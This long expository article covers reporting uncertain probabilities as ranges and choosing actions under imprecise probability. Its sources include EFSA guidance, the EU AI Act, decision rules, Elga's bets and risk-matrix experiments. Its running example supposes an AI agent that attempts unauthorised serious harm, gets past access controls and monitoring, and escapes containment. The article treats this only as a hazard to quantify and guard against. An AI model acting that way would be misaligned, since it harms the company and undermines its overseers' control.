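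The European Food Safety Authority (EFSA), which advises the EU on food risks, tells its assessors always to give the numbers and to put any word for the likelihood after them, as in "66–90% certain (likely)". EFSA says research has shown that people understand this order more consistently.

Printing the numbers next to a category makes its meaning clear but doesn't restore the information lost by choosing a single category. For the agent, "5–20% (very unlikely)" would be clear but would wrongly exclude every probability below 5 percent. Readers also respond differently depending on which outcome is described. People react more negatively to a 10 percent chance of dying than to a 90 percent chance of surviving, so Mastrandrea and colleagues suggest considering both wordings. For the agent, these would be a 0.1 to 16 percent chance of serious harm and an 84 to 99.9 percent chance of no serious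 harm.

### Answers across several categories

EFSA first used the IPCC's scale, in an opinion on bisphenol A, a chemical found in some plastics. After trials, it produced its own version with ranges that don't overlap, so "likely" stops at 90 percent instead of 100. Non-overlapping categories usually force assessors to choose one, but EFSA also lets them specify their own range. They can therefore enter "0.1–16%" for the agent without rounding.

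A range in this format means something slightly different from the probability intervals described earlier. EFSA's *Guidance on Uncertainty Analysis in Scientific Assessments* defines it as a judgment that the probability would lie inside the range if the assessors took more time to specify it precisely. That definition suits an expert who has good evidence but no time to refine the estimate. It suits the agent less well, because its assessors lack evidence and could think for another month without being able to justify any single number. A company that borrows the format should say whether its range reflects a lack of time or a lack of evidence, since a reader might otherwise expect more deliberation to narrow it.

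Assessors do not always set their own ranges, even when they are free to. For EFSA's *Welfare of broilers on farm*, an opinion on chickens raised for meat, experts rated their certainty in each general conclusion by choosing one of three ranges: above 50, 66 to 100, or 90 to 100 percent. They first chose individually, then explained their reasons to one another and agreed on a single range. The 66 to 100 percent range covers "likely" and all the higher categories on the scale.

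Suppose the company used these three options for the conclusion "the agent will cause no serious harm this year", which has a probability between 84 and 99.9 percent. That range does not fit inside 90 to 100 percent, so the experts would have to choose 66 to 100 percent. All three options end at 100 percent, so they give only a minimum level of certainty. That may be enough for a conclusion about how chickens should be kept, but here it would raise the reported upper bound on the probability of harm from 16 to 34 percent and remove the lower bound of 0.1 percent.

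EFSA also separates the uncertainty that assessors have quantified from the uncertainty they have not. In *Reporting uncertainty analysis*, EFSA asks assessors to state the overall result for the quantified part clearly and to describe each source of uncertainty left out of it. For the agent, that description would mention harm by routes missing from the three-step model.

Sometimes no range is worth reporting. *Guidance on Communication of Uncertainty in Scientific Assessments* (Hart, Maxim and colleagues, 2019) lists "inconclusive assessment" among eight ways an EFSA assessment can express uncertainty, alongside precise and approximate probabilities. An entry of 0 to 100 percent for the agent's next version, which nobody has tested, would mean the same. The word "inconclusive" is probably clearer, because a hurried reader might average 0 and 100 and conclude that the probability is 50 percent.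 However, Hart and colleagues found no study of how best to communicate an inconclusive result, and they describe the evidence on the other formats as limited overall.

### Strength of knowledge

Risk researchers at the University of Stavanger in Norway have gone the other way and left the probability as a single number. Flage, Aven and colleagues, in *Concerns, challenges and directions of development for the issue of representing uncertainty*, recommend adding a rating of the knowledge behind it. Under criteria that Flage and Aven proposed, knowledge is weak if any of these is true:

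- the assumptions are strong simplifications
- data are missing or unreliable
- experts disagree
- people do not understand the phenomena well, and models are missing or predict badly.

Knowledge is rated strong only if the assumptions are very reasonable, there is plenty of reliable data, experts broadly agree, and people understand the phenomena well enough for models to predict them with the required accuracy. Knowledge between weak and strong is rated medium.

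The rating is meant for cases in which one group assesses a risk and another decides what to do about it. A minister who receives only "15 percent" from a committee doesn't know how good the committee's evidence is. In this format, the hazard with decades of records becomes "15 percent, strong knowledge". The agent might become "1.3 percent, weak knowledge", using the geometric mean of its range. Both had received risk level 7, but these entries would distinguish them.

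But the reader cannot tell from "weak" how far 1.3 percent could move, or in which direction. The criteria also make it hard to distinguish one new hazard from another, because a single failed condition is enough for a "weak" rating and almost every new hazard lacks reliable data. The current agent, which has been through thousands of trial tasks, and its untested successor would probably both be rated "weak".

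Flage and colleagues test how much each assumption affects the result. In their example, a safety analysis of a process plant assumes that a gas leak would ignite immediately. The analysts then ask how likely a 30-second delay is, for example, and how it would change the expected number of deaths. An unreasonable assumption is much less serious if the result hardly depends on it.

The same test works for the agent, whose upper figure of 16 percent comes from multiplying 50 percent for an attempt, 40 percent for success and 80 percent for failure to contain. The upper figure would rise only to 20 percent if staff could contain nothing, to 32 percent if an attempt were certain, and to 40 percent if the controls stopped nothing. Because the assumption about the controls has the largest effect, it is the best place to start a review of the estimate.

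Flage and colleagues prefer a single probability for practical reasons. They raise the familiar objection that a range needs two arbitrary numbers instead of one. They also report that assessors need a lot of training to think in intervals, and that many do not see what they gain from the second number. They recommend intervals only as a supplement, when the available information supports particular end points.

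They do describe a situation in which a range is easier to agree on than a number. Experts may agree on how the probability depends on an unknown quantity but disagree about the value of that quantity. The earlier credal network was like this, because anyone who chose a probability that the agent can evade monitoring could calculate the probability of harm from it. The end points of the agent's main range also have definite grounds, because both come from evidence about separate steps.

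The objection to intervals is therefore weaker for a hazard like the agent than for one where experts would invent both ends. A rating such as "weak" takes little effort to produce and fits in a spare column of a risk register, but analysts can't multiply by it or use it in most of the decision rules in the next section. The two formats work well together because the range shows how much the answer could change and the rating shows how far to trust the range.

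### Reporting probabilities under the EU AI Act

Reporting formats have legal consequences under the EU AI Act, which imposes stricter duties for riskier systems. *Qualifying and Quantifying Risk Under the EU AI Act*, published in August 2026, points out that neither the Act's impact assessment nor the European Commission's later guidelines give a specific method for calculating risk. Yet companies carry out some of the assessments themselves. For example, the provider of a system on the Act's list of high-risk uses can avoid the high-risk classification by concluding that the system poses no significant risk.

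The paper warns of "risk hacking", in which a company picks whichever interpretation of probability suits it. A company could use the lower bound of a range where a cautious regulator would use the upper bound. It could also estimate probability by dividing the number of observed harms by the number of trials. If no harms have been observed, this estimate is zero, so the company has a reason to collect as little data as possible.

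The proposed remedy is to require estimates under several interpretations. For an agent with 100 clean trials, simple counting gives 0 percent, Laplace's rule gives 0.98 percent, Walley's upper bound with *s* = 2 is 1.96 percent, and the usual 95 percent confidence limit is 2.95 percent. A regulator who sees all four can tell that the zero comes from the counting method. Upper bounds also reverse the incentive to avoid testing. If the company had stopped after 10 clean trials, counting would still give zero, but Walley's upper bound would be 16.7 percent.

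*The Role of Risk Modeling in Advanced AI Risk Management* reports that the EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI explicitly calls on companies that sign it to model systemic risks. The paper says risk estimates can be quantitative, qualitative or a mixture, as in the UK register. It adds that published estimates for AI are largely limited to measurements of what a model can do. A score on a set of hacking puzzles, for example, is evidence about one step towards harm, so it belongs in the description of the evidence. A company that reports the score in place of a probability has not yet estimated the risk.

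### A fairness test reported as a range

*Applications of Risk Science to AI Fairness Evaluation*, also from August 2026, suggested saying "25 to 50 percent" instead of "40 percent" for the chance of inaccurate information. It explains the two ends with familiar events. The chance is at least that of getting two heads in two coin tosses and at most that of getting heads in one toss. The agent's range can be explained the same way, from about the chance of getting ten heads in a row to about the chance of rolling a six.

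Ranges are rare in the reviewed research on fairness tests of hiring systems, where 21 of 28 sets of results gave only point estimates. Any measures of variation described chance variation in the data, and an initial review found no study that formally stated its epistemic uncertainty.

The paper then reanalyses an experiment in which a language model ranked equally qualified candidates whose names suggested they were Black or white men. The researchers compared the two groups' selection rates among the top 50 candidates. By a common American rule of thumb, selection is discriminatory if one group's rate is less than 80 percent of the other's. That happened in 55.4 percent of cases (95 percent confidence interval 54.1 to 56.7). A threshold of about 67 percent, based on statistical significance, lowered the figure to 20.7 percent (19.7 to 21.8). The researchers combined the two intervals into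 a single range for the chance of harm, 19.67 to 56.70 percent.

The gap between the two results, 21 and 55 percent, is much more informative than either confidence interval, which would have suggested an almost exact answer. Combining the two results is questionable, though, because they describe different events. Further testing couldn't show which figure is true, since that depends on what people decide to count as discrimination. Someone who has already chosen a definition needs the figure for that definition, so it would be better to print both, each with its threshold.

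The researchers also designed an "AI Risk Report Card" for people outside the field. It describes the activity, the consequence, its severity, the chance variation and the epistemic uncertainty, and ends with an overall risk level. The researchers rate the knowledge behind their own result as weak because the experiment simplified hiring, for example by leaving out human review. But their sample card gives only the interval from 54.11 to 56.70 percent and replaces the wide range with the words "high uncertainty", so a reader cannot tell that another reasonable threshold would cut the figure by more than half. The researchers say nobody has yet tested how useful the card is.

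### A matrix entry that shows the span

A company that already uses a risk matrix can keep it and change what goes into it. For most hazards the range will fit inside one category, and an ordinary mark is enough. The entry for the agent needs more room:

| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Event and period | The agent causes serious harm that nobody authorised, within one year |
| Probability | 0.1–16% |
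| Likelihood categories (UK scale) | 1 to 4 |
| Severity | £1 million for a leak, £5 million for wrong payments |
| Strength of knowledge | Weak: nobody has observed the whole sequence, and the evidence comes from minor oversteps in tests, account permissions and records of other software faults |
| Main assumption | The three steps are independent; without this, 0–40% and categories 1 to 5 |
| Left out | Harm by any other route |
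| What would narrow the span | 100 realistic attempts to get past the access controls |

On the grid itself, the agent appears as a bar across four cells. The last field names the access controls because that step has the widest range, from 5 to 40 percent, and because the upper figure is most sensitive to it. Walley's model with *s* = 2 shows what the test could do. If 8 of the 100 attempts got past the controls, the range for that step would become 7.8 to 9.8 percent. If 30 did, it would become 29.4 to 31.4 percent. Multiplying by the unchanged ranges for the other two steps gives the new spans:

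| Evidence | Yearly probability | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before the test | 0.1–16% | ● | ● | ● | ● | |
| 8 of 100 attempts succeed | 0.16–3.9% | ● | ● | ● | | |
| 30 of 100 attempts succeed | 0.6–12.5% | | ● | ● | ● | |

One result would remove the highest category in the range and the other would remove the lowest, so the company cannot know in advance whether the test will make the agent look safer. A drill for the staff who contain the damage would be less useful, because even if it lowered their maximum failure rate from 80 percent to 40 percent, the upper probability would fall only to 8 percent and the bar would still cover the same four cells.

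## Choosing an action when the probability is a range

The company that owns the AI agent has to decide whether to pay for extra safeguards, such as human approval of every large payment. Suppose, for simplicity, that any serious harm costs 100 units. The safeguards cost 4 units a year and cut the probability of serious harm that year from *p* to *p*/10. The expected loss for the year is then 100*p* without the safeguards and 4 + 10*p* with them.

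The two losses are equal when 90*p* = 4, which makes *p* about 4.4 percent. This is the decision threshold, the probability at which two available actions have equal expected loss. On average, the safeguards save more than they cost only when *p* is above this threshold. The company can calculate the threshold before anyone estimates a probability, because it depends only on the costs and on how well the safeguards work. If the safeguards cost 15 units, the threshold would be 16.7 percent, which is above the agent's whole range, so the company could stop arguing about the range.

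| Yearly probability of harm | Expected loss without safeguards | Expected loss with safeguards |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1–3% | 0.1–3 | 4.01–4.3 |
| 6–16% | 6–16 | 4.6–5.6 |
| 0.1–16% | 0.1–16 | 4.01–5.6 |

With a range of 0.1 to 3 percent, the company should go without safeguards, because even the largest expected loss without them is smaller than the smallest expected loss with them. With a range of 6 to 16 percent, the opposite is true, and the company should buy them. The agent's actual range includes the threshold, so the choice depends on the company's decision rule.

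### Seven decision rules

Statisticians and philosophers have proposed many rules for choosing with a range or a credal set. Seven common ones give these results for the agent:

| Rule | How it works | Result for the agent |
|---|---|---|
| Worst case (Gamma-maximin) | Take the action with the smallest maximum expected loss | Safeguards (5.6 against 16) |
| Best case | Take the action with the smallest minimum expected loss | No safeguards (0.1 against 4.01) |
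| Hurwicz | Take a weighted average of the worst and best cases | Safeguards if the worst case has a weight above about 0.27 |
| Minimax regret | Take the action with the smallest maximum regret | Safeguards (3.91 against 10.4) |
| Interval dominance | Reject an action if its smallest expected loss is above another action's largest | Either |
| Maximality | Reject an action if some other action has a smaller expected loss at every probability in the range | Either |
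| E-admissibility | Permit an action if it is the best one at some probability in the range | Either |

All seven agree on no safeguards for the range of 0.1 to 3 percent, and on safeguards for 6 to 16 percent.

An action's regret is its expected loss minus the expected loss of the best action at the same probability. The regret from going without safeguards is largest at 16 percent, where the company would expect to lose 16 units instead of 5.6. The regret from buying safeguards is largest at 0.1 percent, where it would expect to lose 4.01 units instead of 0.1.

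For Hurwicz's rule, let *w* be the weight on the worst case. The weighted average is then 0.1 + 15.9*w* without safeguards and 4.01 + 1.59*w* with them. These are equal when *w* is about 0.27. A company would buy the safeguards at any higher weight, so even a fairly optimistic company would buy them.

In this example, each of the first four rules reduces the range to a single figure and compares it with the threshold. A higher probability of harm is worse for the company under either action, so the worst-case rule uses the top of the range and the best-case rule uses the bottom. Minimax regret uses the midpoint, about 8 percent, and Hurwicz's rule uses a point set by the weight. A salesperson who knows that a company uses the worst-case rule therefore only has to argue for a higher upper figure.

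The other three rules differ in how much they permit. If the range were 5 to 16 percent, safeguards would have the smaller expected loss at every probability in it, so maximality and E-admissibility would require them. Interval dominance compares losses at different probabilities, although only one probability can apply at a time. It would still permit going without safeguards, because the smallest expected loss without them, 5, is below the largest with them, 5.6.

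Maximality and E-admissibility can disagree only when there are at least three options. Suppose the company could also buy basic safeguards, which cost 3 units and halve the probability of harm. These are better than no safeguards when the probability is above 6 percent, and better than the full safeguards when it is below 2.5 percent. Maximality permits them because neither alternative beats them across the whole range, but E-admissibility rules them out because they are not the best of the three options at any probability.

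### The dispute over maximality

Supporters of maximality argue that when the evidence does not favour either action, anyone who uses a rule that picks one is claiming knowledge that nobody has. Critics reply that maximality uses almost none of the information in the range. With two actions, the result depends only on whether the range includes probabilities on both sides of the threshold, so someone can make both actions permissible by finding one plausible scenario for each.

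Maximality therefore treats ranges of 0.1 to 5 percent and 4 to 90 percent the same, because both include 4.4 percent. With a range of 4 to 90 percent, going without safeguards could save the company at most 0.4 units and could cost it up to 77, yet the rule permits it. Mogensen and Thorstad (2022) make a similar objection in *Tough enough?*, using the committee metaphor for credal sets, in which one member can keep an action permitted however many others oppose it.

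A supporter can answer that "most of the range" has no meaning until someone assigns weights to its parts. Those weights would be a probability distribution, and averaging over it would produce the kind of single number that the assessors could not justify.

Another criticism of maximality, that it leaves the company where it would be if it thought the two actions exactly equal, is not quite right. A company that was sure the probability was exactly at the threshold would buy the safeguards as soon as their price fell from 4 units to 3.9. Under maximality, the company could still choose either action after that discount, because the threshold would fall only to 4.3 percent, which is still well inside the range.

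The supporters are right that the range alone does not determine which action to take, but the company still has to choose one. It could use maximality to remove clearly bad options and then apply a second rule, such as comparing worst cases, to the rest. Since the second rule will often determine the final choice, the company should select that rule before anyone knows which action it would favour.

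### When to plan for the worst case

The political philosopher John Rawls described three conditions that make it reasonable to judge options by their worst possible outcomes: people have no reliable probabilities, they care little about gains beyond what the cautious option guarantees, and the other options could end in a way they could hardly accept. Stephen Gardiner later used these conditions to defend a precautionary principle for threats such as climate change, provided the threat is realistic.

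Rawls was discussing plain maximin, which compares the worst outcomes and ignores probabilities. For the AI agent, this rule strangely favours going without the safeguards. Harm could still happen with them in place, so the worst outcome is a loss of 104 units with them and 100 without them. The rule would also require the company to cancel the agent, even if that meant giving up 99 units of profit. Gamma-maximin, the worst-case rule in the table, avoids both results because it compares expected losses.

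Economists have long objected that maximin suits only people with an infinite aversion to risk. The objection assumes that people have probabilities to weigh, so it has less force when nobody can give any. It is stronger when the range has known limits, because someone who knows that the chance of a disaster is between 0.02 and 0.05 percent knows enough to limit what they would pay to prevent it.

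Gamma-maximin can still require a large sacrifice for a small improvement in the worst case. If the agent's range were 0.1 to 4.5 percent, the largest expected loss would be 4.5 units without safeguards and 4.45 with them. Under this rule, the company would have to buy the safeguards to improve the worst case by 0.05 units, even though they would increase the expected loss by 3.91 units if the probability were 0.1 percent. Rawls's condition about gains is not met here, because the company has good reason to care about 3.91 units. Minimax regret would favour going without the safeguards.

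The waste adds up when a company has many hazards. Suppose it had fifty, each with a probability range of 0.1 to 5 percent and the same costs as in the agent example. Under the worst-case rule, the company would spend 200 units to lower its largest combined expected loss from 250 to 225, which includes the 200 spent. If every probability were really 0.1 percent, it would expect to lose 200.5 units instead of 5. It might also have no money left to deal with a well-understood hazard that had a 90 percent chance of happening.

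For the agent's actual range, the case for caution is stronger. Using the safeguards could be 3.91 units worse than going without them, or 10.4 units better. This comparison doesn't require knowing the exact probability, but it does require measuring the possible losses on the same scale, which is harder when the loss is human life or the cautious option means giving up an unknown benefit.

### The case for using one number

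Someone who only wants to minimise expected loss doesn't need a range. Suppose the company thinks the yearly probability is equally likely to be 1 percent or 9 percent. Its overall chance of harm is 5 percent, and its expected loss without safeguards is 5 units, the same as if it knew the probability was 5 percent. Expected loss depends only on the mean probability, so two distributions with the same mean lead to the same choice.

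The statistician Leonard Savage used this kind of reasoning to argue against assigning probabilities to probabilities. As Mogensen and Thorstad explain his point, anyone who does so ends up with a single probability, the average. They also describe the philosopher John Broome's advice on climate policy. Broome accepts that the evidence does not settle the probabilities, but he thinks governments should make their best guess and maximise expected value anyway, because expected value theory has such good foundations.

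This approach nearly always gives an answer, and it lets a company compare fifty hazards and spend its money where the expected saving is largest. The difficulty is finding the mean. Earlier sections described several ways of spreading weight over the agent's range, and a log-uniform distribution is another. It gives equal weight to equal ratios, so the part from 0.1 to 1 percent gets as much weight as the part from 1 to 10 percent. Its mean is the width of the range divided by the natural logarithm of the ratio of the upper end to the lower end, so here it is 0.159/ln 160, or about 3.1 percent.

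| How the weight is spread | Mean probability | Expected loss without safeguards | Expected loss with safeguards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Evenly over the yearly probability | 8.05% | 8.05 | 4.81 |
| Evenly over each of the three steps, drawn separately | 3.4% | 3.38 | 4.34 |
| Log-uniform | 3.1% | 3.13 | 4.31 |
| Evenly over the waiting time | 0.5% | 0.51 | 4.05 |

The even spread over probabilities favours using safeguards, and the other three favour going without them. All four are compatible with the assessors' evidence. An analyst who picks one and reports only "8 percent" or "3 percent" has in effect made the company's decision, perhaps without noticing.

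If the company buys the safeguards to minimise expected loss, it is acting as if the probability were at least 4.4 percent. A defender of single numbers could therefore reply that the company cannot avoid taking a side. This is true, but we learn from it only what the company did. People also make choices in complete ignorance, and an observer could work out a probability from those choices without learning anything about the hazard.

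Broome's advice is much more persuasive when the assessors have a reason to prefer one distribution, such as records from similar agents. It is also reasonable when the plausible means all lie on the same side of the threshold. The agent's plausible means fall on both sides, so the company should at least see the result for more than one distribution before it relies on any of them.

### What it is worth to find out more

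The company could also delay its decision and collect more evidence. The value of information is the amount by which knowing more would lower the expected loss. Using the log-uniform distribution, an analyst can calculate the most that any test could be worth:

1. With no further evidence, the company goes without safeguards, because 3.13 is less than 4.31.
2. If it learned the true probability before acting, it would buy safeguards whenever that probability was above 4.4 percent. The log-uniform distribution gives this a chance of about 25 percent.
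3. In those cases it would save 90*p* − 4 units, which ranges from nothing at the threshold to 10.4 units at 16 percent.
4. The average saving, counting zero for all the other cases, is (10.4 − 4 ln 3.6)/ln 160, or about 1.04 units.

The company should therefore pay up to 1.04 units to learn the exact probability, and less for a real test, which would leave some doubt. The company could not calculate this limit from a point estimate of 3.1 percent alone. If it treated that estimate as the exact probability, further research into the probability would be worth nothing.

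The even spread over probabilities gives information a different value, about 0.53 units. The company would then buy safeguards by default, and information would help by showing that it didn't need them. A careful user of single probabilities would keep the whole distribution for such calculations, so the problem is reporting only the mean.

Even without a distribution, the company can check whether a test could change its decision. If only 8 of the 100 attempts in the proposed test of the access controls succeeded, the agent's whole range would fall below the threshold, and all seven rules would favour going without safeguards. If 30 succeeded, the range would still include the threshold, and the rules would still give different answers.

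No result of this test could bring the whole range above the threshold. Even if all 100 attempts succeeded, the lower end would rise only to about 2 percent, because the assessors would still be unsure how often the agent attempts harm and how often staff contain it. A company that follows the best-case rule would go without the safeguards whatever the result, so it has no reason to pay for the test. The test is useful to a company that follows the worst-case rule, since it might show that the safeguards are unnecessary.

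### Elga's two bets

The philosopher Adam Elga thinks that ranges cannot guide a perfectly rational person at all. Elga (2010), in *Subjective Probabilities should be Sharp*, imagines someone who gives rain tomorrow a probability between 10 and 80 percent. She is about to receive two offers, one immediately after the other:

- Bet A loses $10 if it rains and wins $15 if it doesn't.
- Bet B wins $15 if it rains and loses $10 if it doesn't.

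She knows about both bets in advance, learns nothing about the weather between them, and cares only about money. Taking both would guarantee her a $5 gain, so refusing both is a mistake whatever she thinks about rain. Someone with an exact probability of rain would never need to refuse both, because bet A is worth taking if the probability is below 60 percent and bet B if it is above 40 percent.

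With a range of 10 to 80 percent, the expected gain is between −$5 and $12.50 for bet A, and between −$7.50 and $10 for bet B. Many rules for ranges permit her to refuse either bet when she considers it alone. She can therefore follow such a rule each time, refuse both bets, and end up with nothing.

Elga considers several ways to prevent this and rejects them all. One is to bet as if the probability were the midpoint of the range, 45 percent, which would make both bets attractive. But she would then have an exact price, $45, for a ticket that pays $100 if it rains. If her evidence is too vague to justify an exact probability, it seems too vague to justify an exact price as well.

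Another proposal is that refusing bet A should narrow her range to between 60 and 80 percent, so that she takes bet B. This would make her more confident of rain without any new evidence about the weather. By the same reasoning, deciding to wear a rain poncho should make someone more confident that it will rain.

She could instead keep the same beliefs and follow a plan that requires her to accept bet B if she refuses bet A. Elga objects that she can win or lose the same money on bet B whether or not she was offered bet A. Since she cares only about money, he argues, refusing bet B cannot be irrational in one case and acceptable in the other. He makes the same objection to rules that judge the whole sequence of choices.

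In *Errata for Subjective probabilities should be sharp*, Elga (2012) withdraws part of the argument and accepts a point made by Teddy Seidenfeld, Nils-Eric Sahlin and Paul Weirich that the worst-case rule escapes the problem if the person thinks ahead. She can see that if she took bet A, she would also take bet B, because that would guarantee her $5, and that if she refused bet A, she would also refuse bet B and end up with nothing. So under the rule she should take bet A.

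The worst-case rule can also have the odd effect of leading people to pay to avoid relevant information, as Elga points out in the same note. In the earlier dilation example with the painted coin, someone who could buy the £1,000 ticket on heads for £450 would pay up to £50 not to see the coin before buying.

Bradley and Steele (2014), in *Should subjective probabilities be sharp?*, argue that Elga's assumptions about sequences of choices are too strong and that people whose probabilities are ranges can make reasonable sequences of choices. Chandler, in *Subjective Probabilities Need Not Be Sharp*, also finds that Elga's argument falls short. Roberts (2013), in *Fuzzy Credence as Vague Credence*, argues that Elga's argument fails if we treat an imprecise probability as a case of vagueness, like the boundary of a word such as "bald". According to Bradley, most philosophers now think Elga overstated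 his case, though nobody has yet settled on an adequate decision theory for sets of probabilities.

The bets do show that considering linked decisions separately is risky. Someone who compares all four combinations at the start will find that taking both bets beats refusing both by $5 in any weather, so even maximality rules out refusing both. Elga's objection to plans assumes a person who can break them without consequences. A company usually can't, because it signs contracts and other people rely on its budget. But if one department considers each of two linked contracts without knowing about the other, the company can miss a guaranteed gain, as the bettor does.

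### Good enough across the whole range

Engineers and policy analysts who work under deep uncertainty often look for an action that performs acceptably across a wide range of possibilities, even if it is not the best for any of them. This rule is called robust satisficing. Mogensen and Thorstad examine its use in Robust Decision Making, a method the RAND Corporation developed around 2000.

In one early application, David Robalino and Robert Lempert compared three climate policies: a carbon tax, subsidies for energy-efficient technology, and both together. They simulated an economy under 1,611 combinations of assumptions and measured each policy's regret. They also mapped how the best choice depended on the probability of severe climate damage and the probability that the economy departs from standard assumptions about learning and returns to scale. The combined policy was preferable when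 both probabilities were moderate or high, so an analyst could recommend it without giving an exact figure for either.

Mogensen and Thorstad explain robust satisficing as a form of voting. An action gets a vote from each probability distribution in the credal set under which its expected loss is acceptable, and the action with the most votes wins. Under an older rule, Martin Starr's domain criterion, each distribution counts as one vote for the action with the lowest expected loss.

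The older rule can suffer from vote-splitting. If equal parts of the agent's range have equal votes, using safeguards gets 73 percent of the vote and going without them gets 27 percent. But if three suppliers offer slightly different versions of the safeguards, each best in about a third of the range above the threshold, each version gets about 24 percent. Going without then wins, and the company would drop the safeguards because it had more versions to choose from.

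Approval voting avoids this, because several versions of an option can count as acceptable under the same distribution, even if one is best. But Mogensen and Thorstad point out that it works reliably only if "acceptable" is defined by a fixed limit. RAND's analysts usually define it by regret, meaning how far an option falls short of the best one available, and this can change when someone adds an option. A fixed limit also makes more sense for catastrophes, because a catastrophe is just as bad when nothing better was possible.

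Suppose the company accepts an expected loss of up to 5 units. Going without safeguards is then acceptable at probabilities up to 5 percent, and buying them is acceptable up to 10 percent. Buying safeguards is the better choice however anyone weights the range, because it is acceptable at every probability where going without them is, and also between 5 and 10 percent.

The company has to choose the limit carefully, though. With a limit of 4 units, the safeguards are never acceptable, because their cost alone reaches the limit. The rule then selects going without them, even though that could mean an expected loss of 16 units. With a limit of 16 units, both actions are always acceptable, so the rule gives no basis for choosing between them.

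Critics might also say that counting votes reintroduces probabilities. To say that an action does well in "most" of a credal set, someone must measure the parts of the set, and that measure looks much like a distribution over probabilities. The choice of measure can greatly change the result. If the votes follow the log-uniform distribution, going without safeguards gets 75 percent of them under the domain criterion instead of 27 percent.

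Mogensen and Thorstad offer the possible reply that such a measure would be a probability only if exactly one distribution in the set were correct. Many philosophers think the whole set is the correct response to vague evidence, in which case there is no single correct member to be uncertain about. They are not sure how many people this reply will persuade, and they note that RAND's analysts often call probabilities "unknown", as if a true one existed. They also accept that some other voting method may be better than approval voting. With the limit of 5 units, the agent doesn't need to settle the dispute, because the safeguards win under any measure.

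### Requiring more confidence when more is at stake

So far the company has used the same range however much it could lose. But people often accept a rough guess for a small decision and want better evidence for a large one. In *Confidence and decision*, Hill (2013) turned this habit into a rule that a probability judgment should influence a decision only if the decision maker has enough confidence in it, with higher stakes requiring more confidence.

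The later paper *Confidence in Beliefs and Rational Decision Making* (Hill 2018) illustrates the idea with a doctor who gives each of two patients a two-thirds chance of having a disease that calls for invasive treatment. All the tests support this figure for one patient, while the evidence about the other is contradictory. If only the probability counts, the doctor must recommend the same treatment for both. Hill thinks it could be reasonable to be more cautious with the second patient.

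The method replaces one credal set with several, each inside the next. Smaller sets allow more precise statements, but the assessor has less confidence in them. Hill compares this to a scientific community, where the leading scientists may agree on a narrow range while the whole profession agrees only on a wider one. A function called the cautiousness coefficient assigns one of the sets to each decision according to the decision's stakes. The decision maker then applies an ordinary rule to that set, such as the worst-case rule or maximality.

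The earlier discussion of confidence ratings supposed that the agent's assessors had very low confidence that the yearly probability was below 1 percent, low confidence that it was below 16 percent, and high confidence that it was below 33 percent. Suppose the company can also cancel the agent, which would cost it 6.5 units in lost profit for every 100 units that harm would cost. All the costs grow in proportion to the size of the deployment. Combining Hill's method with the worst-case rule gives:

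| Deployment | Cost of harm | Top of the range used | Worst case: no safeguards | Worst case: safeguards | Worst case: cancel | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small trial | 1 | 1% | 0.01 | 0.041 | 0.065 | No safeguards |
| One company | 100 | 16% | 16 | 5.6 | 6.5 | Safeguards |
| Many companies | 10,000 | 33% | 3,300 | 730 | 650 | Cancel |

If the range were fixed, the worst-case rule would give the same answer for all three deployments, because multiplying every cost by 100 does not change their order. With Hill's method, the company can run a trial based on a rough guess without relying on that guess for a large launch. The method also partly answers the complaint that the worst-case rule is too cautious, because the company uses the widest range only when the stakes are high.

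Hill defends the method partly with an example about bets on an urn of 100 balls, of which at least 10 are black and at least 20 are white. Someone might pay no more than $100,000 for a ticket that pays $1 million if the next ball is black. Standard theories of imprecise probability imply that the same person should pay no more than 10 cents for a ticket that pays $1 if the next ball is black. Hill sees no reason why a rational person must keep the two prices in proportion, and shows that the method, which lets them be out of proportion, does not expose anyone to a set of bets that guarantees a loss.

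Another advantage is that experts and decision-makers have separate roles. Experts can say how confident they are in each range, while decision-makers choose how much confidence to require. Decision-makers need to choose this in advance, because otherwise they could pick whichever range supports the action they already want.

The method also gives a company a reason to divide one large decision into many small ones. The company could describe a launch to 10,000 customers as 100 trials with 100 customers each, and use the narrow range for each trial. Each trial would look too small to need safeguards, although together they would carry the same risk as the launch. To prevent this, the company would have to base the required confidence on the total number of customers it expects to reach.

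## Experiments on whether ranges change choices

The decision rules above assume that managers read both ends of a range and act on them. Experiments can test whether people do this. A new format might change people's choices without improving them, or it might change only how they feel about their choices, such as how confident they are.

The experiments described here compared risk matrices with text, exact probabilities with rounded ones, and words with single numbers. None compared a range with a point estimate, so they are only indirect evidence about ranges. They show how much information coarse categories lose and how much the format of a probability can affect a choice.

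### How well people read a risk matrix

Sutherland and colleagues ran two randomised online trials with members of the UK public, 1,426 in the first and 1,273 in the second. Participants saw one or two invented flood risks on a grid with the same five likelihood categories as the UK register. In the first trial, they answered eight basic questions, mostly by reading information off the grid, such as the likelihood of risk A. They also answered 18 questions that involved comparing risks, for example by deciding which of two measures had reduced a likelihood more.

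The comparisons are difficult because each category covers likelihoods five times as high as the one before, so moves of one step on the grid lower the likelihood by very different amounts. Moving a hazard from category 4 to category 3 lowers the midpoint of its band from 15 to 3 percent, a drop of 12 percentage points, but moving one from category 2 to category 1 lowers it from 0.6 to 0.1 percent, a drop of only half a point.

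People who used a standard matrix answered 6.8 of the 8 basic questions correctly, but only 7.6 of the 18 comparisons. People who read a short paragraph instead got 7.2 comparisons right, a difference that was not statistically significant. People who used a matrix with larger cells for higher likelihoods and impacts did slightly better than those who read text, with 7.75 right. These are poor results for a tool that people use mainly to compare hazards. But each matrix showed only one or two risks, and a matrix may have a larger advantage over text when it shows dozens.

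In the second trial, half the participants saw levels numbered 1 to 5, and the other half saw levels numbered 1, 5, 25, 125 and 625. The researchers told both groups that each level was five times the one before. The average comparison score was 7.6 out of 18 with the 1-to-5 labels and 10.4 with the 1-to-625 labels, a difference of about 0.7 standard deviations. Part of the gain came from questions about how many times more likely one risk was than another, which people could answer directly from the new labels, but most of the gain remained when the researchers left those questions out.

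Some of the comparison questions asked for a decision with a right answer, such as which of two likelihoods to reduce, so the higher scores partly reflect better choices. Other questions, with no right answer, asked whether a city should lower a flood risk by one level of likelihood or one level of impact, at the same cost. Participants in the first trial chose to reduce the impact about 55 percent of the time, and the format made no significant difference. Participants in the second trial also preferred to reduce impact, and the new labels did not change this preference even though they greatly improved understanding.

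People's preference for a format was a poor guide to how well they could use it. In the second trial, 42 percent of participants preferred the 1 to 5 labels for making decisions, and 35 percent preferred the multiplying labels. Those who had just used the multiplying labels were about as likely to prefer them as the 1 to 5 labels. A company that asks its managers which format they like may therefore keep the one they understand less well.

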